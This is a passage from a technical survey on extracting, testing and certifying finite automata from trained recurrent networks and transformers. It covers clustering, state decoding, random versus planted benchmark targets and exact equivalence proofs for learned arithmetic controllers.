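Merrill and Tsilivis justify a small κ by considering saturated networks, in which every hidden unit is at its limit of −1 or 1. Two saturated vectors of 100 units that differ in a single unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they are never merged at a threshold of 0.99. They prove that vectors near saturation also stay separate if their saturated versions differ. For κ = 0.01 and 100 units, each vector must lie within about 0.029 of its saturated version, with both scaled to length 1, for the proof to apply. They did not measure this distance in their experiments because the small κ worked without it. A certificate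 would need a measurement or proof that every vector the network can reach is within this distance.

K-means also extracts the wrong two-state machine from the toy network whose hidden number shrinks, if the sample words are short. On words of up to ten letters, the hidden number is either 0 or between 0.83 and 1, so its values form two tight, well-separated clusters.

### Kolen's objection

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) argues that methods of this kind can return illusory finite-state descriptions, for two reasons. A network can be sensitive to initial conditions, so that tiny differences between hidden vectors grow with each letter. Observing a continuous system through a few discrete outputs can also suggest a computation that the system does not perform.

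For example, suppose a network's hidden state is a number h between 0 and 1. Each letter replaces h with 2h if h is below ½ and with 2 − 2h otherwise, which two ReLU units can compute. The network accepts if h is below ½. If two values of h differ by a millionth, the difference doubles with each letter as long as both values are on the same side of ½. It can exceed half the range after 19 letters, so the network may accept from one value and reject from the other. A cluster that contains both values therefore doesn't determine the network's later behaviour. The same letter appears to lead from it to different clusters at random, although the network is deterministic. Step 3 of the k-means method keeps only the most frequent transition, so the extracted automaton doesn't show this inconsistency.

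Kolen's objection concerns two nearby vectors in the same trained network. Wang and colleagues believed they had answered it with an experiment that instead tests whether the start vector affects training. They gave each of the ten networks for a grammar a different random start vector before training it, and with enough clusters extraction was reliable for all ten. To test Kolen's objection, one would take vectors from one cluster, start the network from each one, feed it the same long continuations, and compare the outputs.

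Some of their other results are better evidence. Grammar 5 consists of the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A network fully trained on this grammar classified all 100,000 words of 200 letters correctly, so any differences within its clusters had not grown enough to change an answer. The network for grammar 4 was perfect on short words and almost always wrong at 200 letters, as Kolen's objection would predict. But a slow drift like the toy network's would have the same effect, so we cannot identify the cause from the accuracy figures.

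Merrill and Tsilivis found that extraction became easier when training continued after the network had reached 100% accuracy. For grammar 6, extracting a correct DFA from the network took far fewer sample words after 20 passes through the training data than after two. For the first six grammars, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training went on. They tentatively suggest that training enlarges the weights and pushes the hidden units towards saturation, where a small change in a unit's input hardly changes its output. Small differences then tend to die out instead of growing. If this is right, Kolen's first condition does not hold for these networks, but it could hold for others.

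Another way to handle ambiguous transitions is to use them to improve the clusters. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici group hidden vectors by what follows from them and ignore the distances between them. Their algorithm starts with a single state. It splits a state if the vectors in it give different outputs, or if one input takes them to different states. It merges states whose recorded futures never conflict, and it stops when every recorded transition has only one outcome.

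They applied the method to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences from a 30-word language. The data came from 200 sentences, such as "boys that see girl like woman". After the first round of splitting, the machine had five states. When it read "woman", it sometimes moved to a state that predicted the end of the sentence where the grammar did not allow one. The network made no errors on these sentences, so the error came from the machine, which needed further splitting. Splitting stops when the recorded transitions are deterministic. The resulting machine is consistent with the 200 sentences, but two vectors in the same state may still lead to different states on a longer sentence.

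An inductive invariant would settle Kolen's objection for a given network, because its transition conditions also cover vectors that no sample reached.

### Decoding the states of the minimal automaton

The methods above build an automaton from the hidden vectors. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) instead started from the known minimal automaton of the target language and looked for its states in the network. They generated about 500 random regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and for each language trained a recurrent network on 1,000 words. Half the words were in the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the letters of accepted words until the automaton rejected them.

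They then ran the network and the minimal automaton side by side on the same words and trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the network's hidden vector. Decoding accuracy is the share of positions in a word where the prediction is correct, averaged over words. Nonlinear decoders, including small neural networks, did no better than linear ones, which draw flat boundaries between states. Accuracy fell as the minimal automaton grew, and Michalenko and colleagues describe it as "in general not very high".

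The match improved after they grouped states into "superstates". At each step, a program tried merging every pair of states and kept the merger that gave the highest decoding accuracy. Merging always makes the task easier, and with only one state left any decoder scores 100%, so they compared the results with random mergers. Their method needed fewer mergers than random merging to reach 90% accuracy. Many of the mergers were also easy to interpret. In a language of simple email addresses, the first ones joined states used to read the same kind of letter sequence in different parts of the address.

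In a minimal automaton, for any two states in a superstate, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that classifies every word correctly must therefore have different hidden vectors for the two states, so some decoder can tell them apart, though its boundaries may be complicated. When decoding fails, either the network does not separate the states and misclassifies some words, or it separates them in a way that the decoder does not capture. Michalenko and colleagues favour the first explanation, because even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training data perfectly. They required the networks to reach only a threshold accuracy, so some may well have misclassified the words that distinguish the merged states.

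The automaton with superstates accepts every word the minimal automaton accepts, and usually others. It could serve as a certificate for a one-sided specification if it also accepts every word the network accepts and the specification permits all the extra words. Michalenko and colleagues claim only that the first condition holds with high probability. The second can easily fail. For example, merging Even and Odd gives a machine that accepts every word, so it can't show that a network accepts only words with an even number of 1s.

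### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Because the minimal automaton is unique for a given behaviour, two networks with the same outputs on all words have the same minimal automaton, even if they compute those outputs differently. The earlier networks that count 1s modulo 6 and modulo 3 are an example. Only the modulo 6 network tracks whether the count is odd or even, and minimisation deletes this information.

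If a recurrent network matches a minimal automaton on all words, each hidden vector it can reach belongs to exactly one of the automaton's states, because the vector determines all the network's future outputs. When the network reads a letter, its new vector belongs to the state that the automaton moves to. The minimal automaton therefore describes the least information that the hidden vector must carry. All networks with the same behaviour share this automaton, so it cannot distinguish between them. The automaton before minimisation can reveal more, as the falling state counts of Merrill and Tsilivis suggest.

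*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in 30 small recurrent networks. Each had six hidden units and learned to report, after every letter of a six-letter binary word, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The minimal automaton for this task has two states, Even and Odd.

To find out which hidden units carry the odd-or-even information, He and colleagues ran a network separately on two three-letter prefixes, a base and a donor. They replaced the values of some hidden units in the base run with those from the donor run, then let the network read three more letters. The intervention succeeded if the output was correct for the donor prefix followed by those letters. There are 512 combinations of base, donor and final letters, so they could calculate the success rate exactly for every set of hidden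 units. The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one training run, this set shrank from four units to three while accuracy rose only from 63 of the 64 words to all 64.

The experiment confirms that networks with equal accuracy can store information in different places. The 30 networks may still follow the same algorithm, switching between two internal states that they spread over different numbers of units. They may also behave differently on words of other lengths, since the perfect scores cover only six-letter words.

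He and colleagues also built two systems with identical input-output behaviour, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

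In larger models, He and colleagues tested claims about attention heads, the components of a transformer that copy information between positions. A typical claim was that at most k heads are enough to carry a task's answer with a success rate above some threshold. They tested 223 such claims on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They call these results certificates, but each is a statistical test with at most a 5% chance of confirming a false claim, and in this respect resembles a PAC guarantee.

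Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy but used different circuits. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two attention heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed exactly three. One successful pair proves that two heads are enough, but proving that no pair is enough means ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. For DFAs, by contrast, runs alone can prove that a number of states is too small but not that it is enough.

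### Looking for known states in transformers

Clustering can also suggest states that training did not create. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this with transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like an automaton that changes state at random and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The hidden Markov models had four states and six symbols. In the easy version, three of the states each emitted a characteristic symbol more than 70% of the time. The medium and hard versions had the same transition probabilities, but their symbols revealed less about the state.

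Abdullah X trained five small transformers on each version, sorted their internal vectors into four clusters and matched the clusters to the true states. He then estimated the transition probabilities between clusters on new sequences and measured how far they were from the true ones using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For comparison, he did the same with shuffled cluster labels and with an untrained transformer.

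| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but so did clusters from an untrained transformer. Recent symbols reveal most of the state, and random weights preserve enough of that information for clustering to find it. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version.

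Interventions tested whether the transformers used these clusters. Replacing an internal vector with one from another cluster changed the output more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium and 0.002 in the hard.

All the models came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) This standard is too loose for the hard version, because a model that ignored its input could meet it. By the probabilities given in the paper, even exact knowledge of the current state would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always using the average symbol frequencies. The hard version therefore does not show that a transformer can predict almost perfectly without distinct states, since the missing states may only mean that the transformers had learned very little.

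### Whether a correct automaton is readable

An automaton that matches the network exactly may still be hard for a person to understand. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) explains an automaton's decision about one word by identifying the letters responsible. In the main version of the framework, the length of the word is fixed. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of positions whose letters guarantee the result, whatever the other letters are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of positions where changing the letters can reverse the result.

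One of their automata accepts every five-letter word with a b in the third position, so that b is enough on its own for it to accept bbbbb. But the automaton reaches an accepting state after the first two letters of bbbbb and stays there, so a reader who follows the path would credit the first two b's. The path doesn't show which letters were necessary.

Finding one abductive explanation is fast. The program starts with all the positions in the word and tries to drop each in turn. It drops a position if the automaton gives the same result whatever letters fill that position and those already dropped. This takes O(smn²) time for a DFA with m states, an alphabet of s letters and a word of n letters.

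The number of explanations can grow exponentially with word length, even for a tiny DFA. Suppose a four-state DFA reads words over a and b in pairs of letters and accepts if every pair contains at least one a. On a word of forty a's, each abductive explanation contains one letter from each of the 20 pairs, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them. All are correct and all have 20 letters, so none is an obvious choice. The word has only 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair, because changing both letters of any pair to b makes the DFA reject.

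Conversely, a huge DFA can have very short explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that some languages need DFAs with at least 2^n states, although every explanation of every decision has at most a constant number of positions. A simple example is the language of words whose n-th letter from the end is an a, where that one letter is the whole explanation for any accepted word. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how easily a person can follow an automaton's decisions.

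To summarise many explanations, Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each position by the share of all abductive explanations that include it. One rejected path through a maze had eight explanations, and the eleventh move appeared in five of them, so its score was 0.625. Computing these scores requires finding every explanation. Their program did this within a ten-minute limit for many automata and words, including some decisions of a nondeterministic automaton with 30,590 states that detects malicious network traffic. About 1,000 attempts on the maze problems ran out of time. Across the tests, decisions had on average 50 abductive explanations, with 11 positions in each. The experiments measured speed and did not test whether people found the explanations useful.

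Such an explanation applies to a network only if the network and the automaton agree on every word the explanation covers. For short words, a researcher can check this by running the network on each one, without a proof for the whole network. Over a two-letter alphabet, the explanation of bbbbb covers the 16 five-letter words whose third letter is b, so 16 runs show whether that letter alone guarantees acceptance. For a 40-letter word with 20 fixed positions, the same check takes 1,048,576 runs.

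## Controlled comparisons of planted and random target automata

When experimenters train a network on a planted target, an automaton they already know, they can compare the extraction method's result with it. A random target has a chosen number of states but random transitions and outputs, so a method cannot succeed on it merely because it suits counters or brackets. An automaton can be both planted and random. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, for example, used random ten-state DFAs to label their training words.

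A planted target automaton is guaranteed to describe the network only if the experimenter built it into the weights. If the experimenter only used it to label the training words, it describes what the network should have learned, which may differ from what the network did learn.

### Why random automata rarely shrink

Minimisation seldom removes anything from a random automaton. Carrasco and Yovine prove this for Moore machines with n states under these conditions:

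- every transition leads to a state chosen uniformly and independently from all n;
- every state independently receives a label from a fixed finite list, which determines its output and the letters that may follow;
- two independently chosen labels can differ;
- every label permits at least three letters.

The probability that any two states are equivalent then tends to zero as n grows, and the same holds for the states reachable from the start state. An ordinary DFA is the special case with two labels, accept and reject, and every letter permitted.

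The proof follows a pair of states through the rounds of partition refinement. A pair survives round 0 if its two states have the same label. It survives each later round if, in addition, every permitted letter leads either to a single shared state or to a pair that survived the round before. Let s_t be the probability that a given pair survives t rounds. If label j has probability ρ_j and permits k_j letters, then approximately

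s_{t+1} = Σ_j ρ_j² · s_t^{k_j}, with s_0 = Σ_j ρ_j².

With two equally likely outputs and three letters, s_0 is 0.5. After one round the value is 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625, and after two it is 0.5 × 0.0625³, or about 0.00012.

This calculation treats every state it reaches as new. Following one pair for two rounds involves up to 26 states, so in a 30-state automaton some of them will almost certainly be the same. For an automaton with n states, Carrasco and Yovine bound the resulting error by 32/n after one round and 338/n after two. The two-round bound falls below 0.00012 only when the automaton has more than about 2.8 million states.

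The approximation also misses the main way random states become equivalent. Two states move to the same next state on a given letter with probability 1/n, and then no word beginning with that letter can separate them. Once s_t is much smaller than 1/n, shared successors matter more than the recursion. For 1,000 states, a third round of the recursion gives about 9 × 10⁻¹³, but the probability that two states have the same output and the same three successors is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, over 500 times larger.

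Carrasco and Yovine therefore use the recursion only for the early rounds, whose number grows like log log n, and finish with a counting argument. States that never separate must form equivalence classes, and every letter must map each class into a single class. They show that the expected number of such partitions tends to zero.

The simplest arrangement is two states with the same output and identical rows in the transition table. The number of letters matters because such pairs become rarer as it grows. With n states, k letters and equally likely accept and reject outputs, the expected number of pairs is (n − 1)/(4n^(k−1)). For 1,000 states, this gives about 250 pairs with one letter, 0.25 with two and 0.00025 with three.

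With two letters, the expected number of these pairs stays near ¼ however large the automaton is. If the pairs occur almost independently, about e^(−1/4), or 78%, of tables contain none. In *Asymptotic enumeration of minimal automata* (2012), Bassino, David and Sportiello had earlier counted minimal automata among DFAs whose states are all reachable. For such DFAs the same estimate rises to about 85%, because every state except the start needs a transition leading into it, which spreads the transitions more evenly and makes shared successors rarer. So random two-letter automata are usually minimal, but a substantial minority are not, even at large sizes.

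Carrasco and Yovine point out that a learner tested on random automata will seldom be given two duplicate states, although handling duplicates is often crucial for the learner to be correct and to terminate. It still has to recognise when different words lead to the same state. A high score on random targets is evidence that it can do this, but almost no evidence that it can merge duplicates.

### Planting redundancy on purpose

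An experimenter can guarantee duplicate states by copying each state of a small minimal automaton and sending every transition to a randomly chosen copy of the correct next state. Making 200 copies of each state in a five-state automaton over three letters gives 1,000 states and a transition table that looks disordered. If the start state can reach a copy of every original state, partition refinement reduces the machine to exactly five states. An inductive invariant has 4,001 conditions for the large machine and 21 for the quotient.

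Redundant states test a method's merging only if the method encounters them. If the 1,000-state machine is used only to label training words, it gives the same labels as the five-state machine, so the copied states have no effect on the network. They would not affect L* either, because it uses only outputs. To test merging, the experimenter has to put the copies in the network's weights or in the automaton given to the minimiser. The earlier network with one on/off unit per letter is a target of this kind, since it reaches over a million hidden states and has a two-state quotient. In 2013, Babaali and Knaplund, whom Carrasco and Yovine cite, constructed a family of automata that are generically non-minimal.

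### Size and difficulty of testing

A minimal automaton with few states can be very hard to test, even though some with many states are easy. For example, a 1,000-state counter over 0 and 1 accepts when the number of 1s is a multiple of 1,000. Suppose a learner proposes a DFA that accepts only words with no 1s. The shortest word that exposes the error has 1,000 letters. But about 1.8% of random words of 2,000 letters contain exactly 1,000 ones, so a tester who tries random words of that length finds the error after 56 words on average.

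Testing a combination lock takes much shorter words than testing the counter, but far more of them. The lock is a DFA that accepts exactly the words beginning with a secret code of 20 binary letters and sends every wrong letter to a dead state. It has only 22 states, but to tell it from a DFA that rejects everything, a tester may have to try all 1,048,576 codes, as with the earlier 23-state DFAs that each err on a single 20-letter word.

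Random automata usually avoid both difficulties, because short words reveal their differences. The learner in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* relies on such words. It receives random binary words of one fixed length, each with one accept-or-reject label. For all but a vanishing fraction of transition tables, it predicts the labels of new words of that length with error at most ε. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the word length and 1/ε. An adversary may choose the accepting states after seeing the table.

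The polynomial bound is weak here. In the paper's basic construction, when the word length equals the number of states, the first batch of examples grows as the 573,722nd power of the number of states. Like a PAC guarantee, the result also covers only random words, so a predictor that always rejects would satisfy it on the combination lock.

The same paper measures how quickly the starting state of a random automaton stops affecting its current state. If the same random word is run from two different states of an n-state random automaton, the two runs are still in different states after n letters for about 37% of words. Reducing this fraction to 1/n takes about n ln n letters, or roughly 100 when n is 30. The 37% and n ln n figures are limits for large n. In the counter, the two runs never meet, because each letter sends different states to different states. A network trained on random automata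 can therefore often rely on recent letters, while a network trained on a counter has to retain information from the whole word.

### Random targets in DeepDFA

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) compared several ways of recovering random DFAs from labelled words. The targets were both random and planted, because a program randomly generated five automata for each of six combinations of size and alphabet, and those automata labelled the training and test words. The training words had up to 30 letters and the test words 90, or 50 and 150 for the largest targets.

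DeepDFA is a recurrent network built to resemble an automaton. It has a fixed maximum number of states, 100 or 200 in these tests, and its hidden vector gives the probability of being in each state. Each letter has a matrix of transition probabilities learned by gradient descent. A temperature parameter controls how close these probabilities are to 0 and 1. After training, a program extracts a DFA at a temperature near zero and minimises it with Hopcroft's algorithm.

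One comparison method searches for the smallest DFA consistent with every training label. Another trains an ordinary recurrent network and extracts a DFA from it with the L* method of Weiss and colleagues. The table gives the average number of states in the DFAs from each method, and the accuracy of the L* extractions on the test words. The DeepDFA and L* figures cover only the best five of ten runs. The third column is a rough estimate, explained below, of how many of the target's states are reachable.

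| Target states | Letters | Reachable, estimated | DeepDFA | Smallest consistent DFA | L* extraction | L* accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 3 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 296.1 | 97.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 196.7 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 389.6 | 69.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | out of memory | 77.0 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 28.2 | 28.0 | out of memory | 372.9 | 61.7% |

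DeepDFA's accuracy was at least 99.9% in every row, yet for two letters it returned well under the nominal number of states. Unreachable states can probably account for a fall from 20 to 14. Duplicates cannot, since a random two-letter DFA has on average only about 0.25 duplicate pairs. In a uniformly random table with n states and k letters, the reachable fraction x approximately satisfies x = 1 − e^(−kx), because a state is unreachable when none of the kxn transitions from reachable states leads to it. The reachable fraction is therefore about 80% for two letters and 94% for three.

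Umili and Capobianco intended every state to be reachable. Their program first gives each state a transition to a random higher-numbered state, then fills in the remaining transitions at random. But the first step leads into state 2 only if state 1's transition happens to go there, so it doesn't guarantee reachability as they claim. Targets in such benchmarks should therefore be minimised before sizes are compared, because a method that returns 14 states for a 20-state target may have recovered it exactly.

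The automata from L* are large for a different reason, which is that the trained networks themselves had many more states than the targets. An L* hypothesis never has more states than the network's minimal automaton, so the networks trained on 20-state, two-letter targets had on average at least 197 inequivalent states, although the extracted automata agreed with the target on 99.9% of test words. Umili and Capobianco describe L* extraction as overestimating the state count, possibly because of overfitting. It does overestimate the target's state count, but an automaton of the target's size would have been too small to describe the network.

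Averages can hide how much these failures vary between runs. On the sixth Tomita grammar, which needs three states, L* extraction returned an average of 170.6 states over five runs, with a standard deviation of 374.7. Those figures are consistent with four runs that found the correct three states and one that returned 841.

Errors in the training labels affect the methods differently. When Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the labels, the search for the smallest consistent DFA ran out of memory on every random target, because a consistent DFA must also reproduce the errors. DeepDFA kept an average accuracy between 93.6% and 99.6%, but for targets with 30 states and three letters, it returned an average of 55.1 states. These averages cover all ten runs, so part of the increase may come from including the worse half of the runs.

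Umili and Capobianco also argue that DeepDFA avoids the gap between network and automaton, because the network turns into a DFA. The network is exactly a DFA only at temperature zero. In their settings the temperature starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 in each of at most 200 passes through the data, so training ends at about 0.82 or higher. They report that the trained network and its discrete version have equal accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8. Equal accuracy on a test set is evidence that the two behave alike, but does not prove it. Deploying the discrete version would remove the gap, because the deployed system would be the automaton itself.

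### Hidden counters, checksums and workflows

All these targets label finished words. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) instead planted automata in an environment where a network had to act. At each step, the network chose the next letter with probability one half, and otherwise the letter was random. The network saw the letters but not the automaton's state, and it received a reward only if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Because the automaton was known, Allchin could compute the best achievable reward and train a linear decoder to predict the true state from the network's hidden vector. The study did not extract an automaton, so it tests whether the target's states are present in the network but does not certify the network's behaviour.

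The counters in the study read a binary number and track its value modulo k. A recurrent network trained directly on the correct states predicted them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so the design could represent every counter tested. Learning from reward was less reliable. For k = 3, the networks earned 94% of the best possible reward, and their states were as easy to decode as those of a reference network that also received the correct state during training. For k = 11, they earned 46%, and the decoder's gain over always guessing the most common state was 31% of the reference network's. The decline between k = 3 and k = 11 was uneven, and there were only five networks for each k.

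The number of states did not determine which targets were hard. One of Allchin's two-state automata tracks parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even, and the weaker of his two training algorithms never did better than random play on it, even with five times the training. Computing the value of a binary input modulo 2 also needs two states, but the answer depends only on the last letter. Allchin attributes the difference to the parity automaton being a permutation automaton, in which no letter sends two different states to the same state. Different states therefore stay different whatever letters follow, so the network has to keep track from the first letter to the last.

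He then tested this idea on 153 new random, planted automata with three to seven states. In 103, each letter was a random permutation of the states, and in the other 50, each transition was uniformly random. He kept only automata on which skilled play clearly beat random play, so neither group is a random sample. The decoder recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50.

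A network can behave correctly without distinguishing equivalent states, so a decoder may fail on a target that contains duplicates even when the network's behaviour is correct. Carrasco and Yovine's theorem gives little assurance that automata this small are free of duplicates, and it does not cover random permutations. Allchin had not minimised his targets, but he repeated the scoring after merging states with the same optimal value and the same optimal actions at every remaining length, a condition that equivalent states always meet. None of the 153 classifications changed.

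Most of the networks that failed had not learned the task, so the failures are also not evidence of networks solving it another way. A network earned at least 85% of the best possible reward without a decodable state in only two of the 106 cases, and the median was 48%.

For less artificial targets, Allchin used automata learned from existing software and records. The minimal automaton from a barcode checksum was a permutation automaton with 20 states and ten letters. The decoder did barely better than guessing on it, although training directly on the states again worked. Seven logs of real processes, such as loan applications, procurement and billing, gave automata in which some letters merge states, and networks learned all of them. Five of these seven automata had only two states. The automata approximate the logs and omit much of the workflows behind them, so the contrast is better evidence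 about checksums than about how hard real workflows are to learn.

### When the network departs from its planted target

A certificate for a trained network should describe the network even where training missed its target. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an experiment with image classifiers instead of sequence models and small causal models instead of automata.

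Each image showed three handwritten digits in red or green ink. The first digit selected one of the other two, and the network had to report whether the selected digit was at least 5. A separate part of the network read each digit and ended in a single on/off unit. In the images available to the auditor, large digits were always red and small ones always green, so the auditor could not tell whether a unit responded to shape, colour, both together or either. With four possibilities for each of the three digits, 64 candidate descriptions fit the observations.

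In 20 of the networks, Khanzadeh and colleagues planted the answer by training each unit towards one of the four possibilities, chosen at random. Their procedure looked for an edit to the image, such as recolouring a digit, for which the remaining candidates made different predictions. It ran the network on the edited image, discarded the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeated this until no permitted edit could distinguish the remaining candidates. For edits that changed at most two features, it needed at most six runs, the fewest that can distinguish 64 candidates in the worst case.

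The units behaved as planted in 98% of cases. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked every certificate for these 20 networks against the network on all the permitted edits, and all the certificates were correct. In the remaining cases, the certificates must therefore have matched the network rather than the target. This is possible because the procedure uses only the network's outputs and the list of candidates.

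The procedure can also fail when none of its candidates describes the network. Ten further networks had a unit that encoded the size of the first digit, but their output depended on a second, hidden route instead. Once the auditor could also change the units directly, none of the 64 candidates described such a network. The procedure still finished with the surviving candidates in agreement, and all the resulting certificates were false. Every candidate predicted that changing the unit would affect the output, so the procedure did not test that change. A separate check afterwards, using twenty randomly chosen changes, exposed 93% of the false certificates. The W-method has the same weakness when a network has more states than the assumed limit m.

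## Exact proofs for particular networks

An auditor who can only run a network has to assume something about it, such as a limit on its number of states. A proof that uses the network's weights can remove that assumption. Researchers have produced such proofs for a few small networks. The proofs differ in how the weights were obtained, which inputs are covered and which assumptions remain.

### Controllers that learned arithmetic

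Papazov and colleagues took the same set of controllers through training, extraction, merging and proof. Each controller moves over an unbounded grid. For binary addition, the grid starts with two numbers separated by a plus sign, and the controller must perform schoolbook addition until only the sum is left.

The training data came from a hand-designed expert automaton. Each trace recorded what the expert read and wrote and where it moved at every step, but not its internal state. For binary addition, several controllers trained on just 25 traces, with numbers of at most three digits, passed every test on 5,000-digit numbers. The longest of these additions takes 50,070,010 steps, and a single wrong move would have counted as a failure.

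The main type of controller is a recurrent network with no nonlinear function in its update. Each symbol x has its own matrix A[x], and the hidden vector changes by

h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}.

Two more matrices for each symbol turn h_{t−1} into scores for every symbol the controller could write and every move it could make. The controller picks the symbol and the move with the highest scores.

Papazov and colleagues show that the training traces do not determine the algorithm. The expert controller for binary addition has 11 states, one of which scans the left number. They replaced this state with four that count the digits, and made the controller stop at the fourth digit. The altered controller has 14 states and matches the expert at every step on all 196 pairs of numbers with at most three digits, but on 1111 + 1 it stops before completing the sum. A similar controller for multiplication has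 38 states, compared with the expert's 32. It matches every trace on numbers of at most five digits but stops at the sixth digit of the left number.

In the two experiments with networks large enough to represent these false controllers, five of six configurations still passed the longest tests, so training seems to favour rules that keep working. Papazov and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

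For any two DFAs, there is an input length up to which agreement proves that they are equivalent, but no algorithm can compute such a length for every pair of grid controllers. Longer tests therefore cannot prove equivalence in general. The proof constructs two controllers from a Turing machine. On an input of length L, both simulate the machine's first L steps, and they act differently at the end only if it has halted by then. The controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when the machine never halts. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient test length, running the finitely many tests up to that length would decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

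### Two ways to read out the automaton

Metric extraction builds the automaton from recorded hidden vectors:

1. Run the controller on sample inputs and record its hidden vectors, the symbols it reads and its actions.
2. Link any two vectors whose distance is at most ε. Each connected group becomes a state.
3. If a symbol leads from one state to several, merge those successors.
4. If two vectors in the same state produce different actions on the same symbol, halve ε and start again.
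5. Once every recorded transition has a single outcome, minimise the result with Hopcroft's algorithm.

For binary addition, 100 runs gave an automaton with 23 states, or 22 after minimisation. For decimal multiplication, 2,000 runs gave 195 states, or 182 after minimisation. If a symbol never occurred in some state during the runs, the automaton has no transition for that pair, and minimisation does not add one.

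Argmax readout also works on a second type of controller, in which every column of every matrix is a probability distribution. Column j of A[x] gives the probabilities of the next states when the controller is in state j and reads x. After ordinary training, Papazov and colleagues trained the controllers for another 5,000 updates with a growing penalty on distributions that spread their probability over several outcomes. In the binary arithmetic controllers, every distribution then had a probability above 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ on one outcome. Taking the largest entry in each column gives a complete automaton without running the controller, much as DeepDFA does at a temperature near zero.

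### The eight equivalence proofs

The expert for binary addition has 11 states, while the two extracted controllers have 22 and 17 after minimisation. All three act identically on every valid addition. Their sizes can differ because the minimal automaton is unique only for a behaviour defined on every word. Some symbols never occur at some points of an addition, and the machines may treat these impossible cases differently. An ordinary equivalence check on all words would report that the machines differ.

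The proof therefore has to establish which symbols can occur. For binary addition, it divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as scanning towards the plus sign or carrying a 1. Each phase lists the symbols that may come next and the states the extracted controller may be in. For every permitted symbol, the proof checks that the expert and the controller write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive in matching states of the next phase. These checks serve the same purpose as the transition conditions in an inductive invariant.

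An argument about the arithmetic then shows that the phases cover every possible addition. Call the left number A and the digits of the right number b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, starting from the right. After k rounds, the grid holds

A + b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2^(k−1) b_{k−1}.

Each round adds the next digit and uses it up, so the process ends with the correct sum, however long the two numbers are.

| Task | Extraction | States after minimisation | Transition checks |
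|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | metric | 22 | 50 |
| Binary addition | argmax | 17 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | metric | 61 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | argmax | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | metric | 52 | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | metric | 182 | 1,509 |
| Universal simulation | metric | 44 | 160 |
| Universal simulation | argmax | 28 | 162 |

In all three tasks with two extractions, the smaller automaton needed more checks than the larger one. For binary multiplication, the proof for the 52-state controller distinguishes 94 phases, compared with 67 for the 61-state controller. So the number of states alone does not predict the size of this kind of proof.

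A program verifies the transition checks. The arguments about unlimited lengths are ordinary written mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated them, and Papazov and colleagues checked them by hand.

The universal controllers learned from traces of five Turing machines, but the proofs cover every Turing machine that works on binary words. The proof for the metric controller excludes the empty input because no sampled run started on a blank cell, so the extracted automaton has no transition for that case and cannot take the first step. The argmax controller has a transition for every symbol and also handles the empty input.

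### From the extracted controller to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted controllers. Papazov and colleagues also prove a theorem for applying such proofs to the trained networks. If a network and its extracted automaton produce the same traces on all valid inputs, merging the automaton's equivalent states keeps those traces the same, so a proof about the merged automaton also applies to the network. The theorem depends on an assumption about the network, and this assumption is different for each of the two extraction methods.

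Metric extraction requires graph stability, meaning that at the chosen ε, adding any further valid runs to the sample would leave the extracted graph unchanged except for the names of its states. The extracted graph then describes every run of the network correctly, because adding a run to the sample produces a graph that contains that run, and by assumption this graph is the same as the original.

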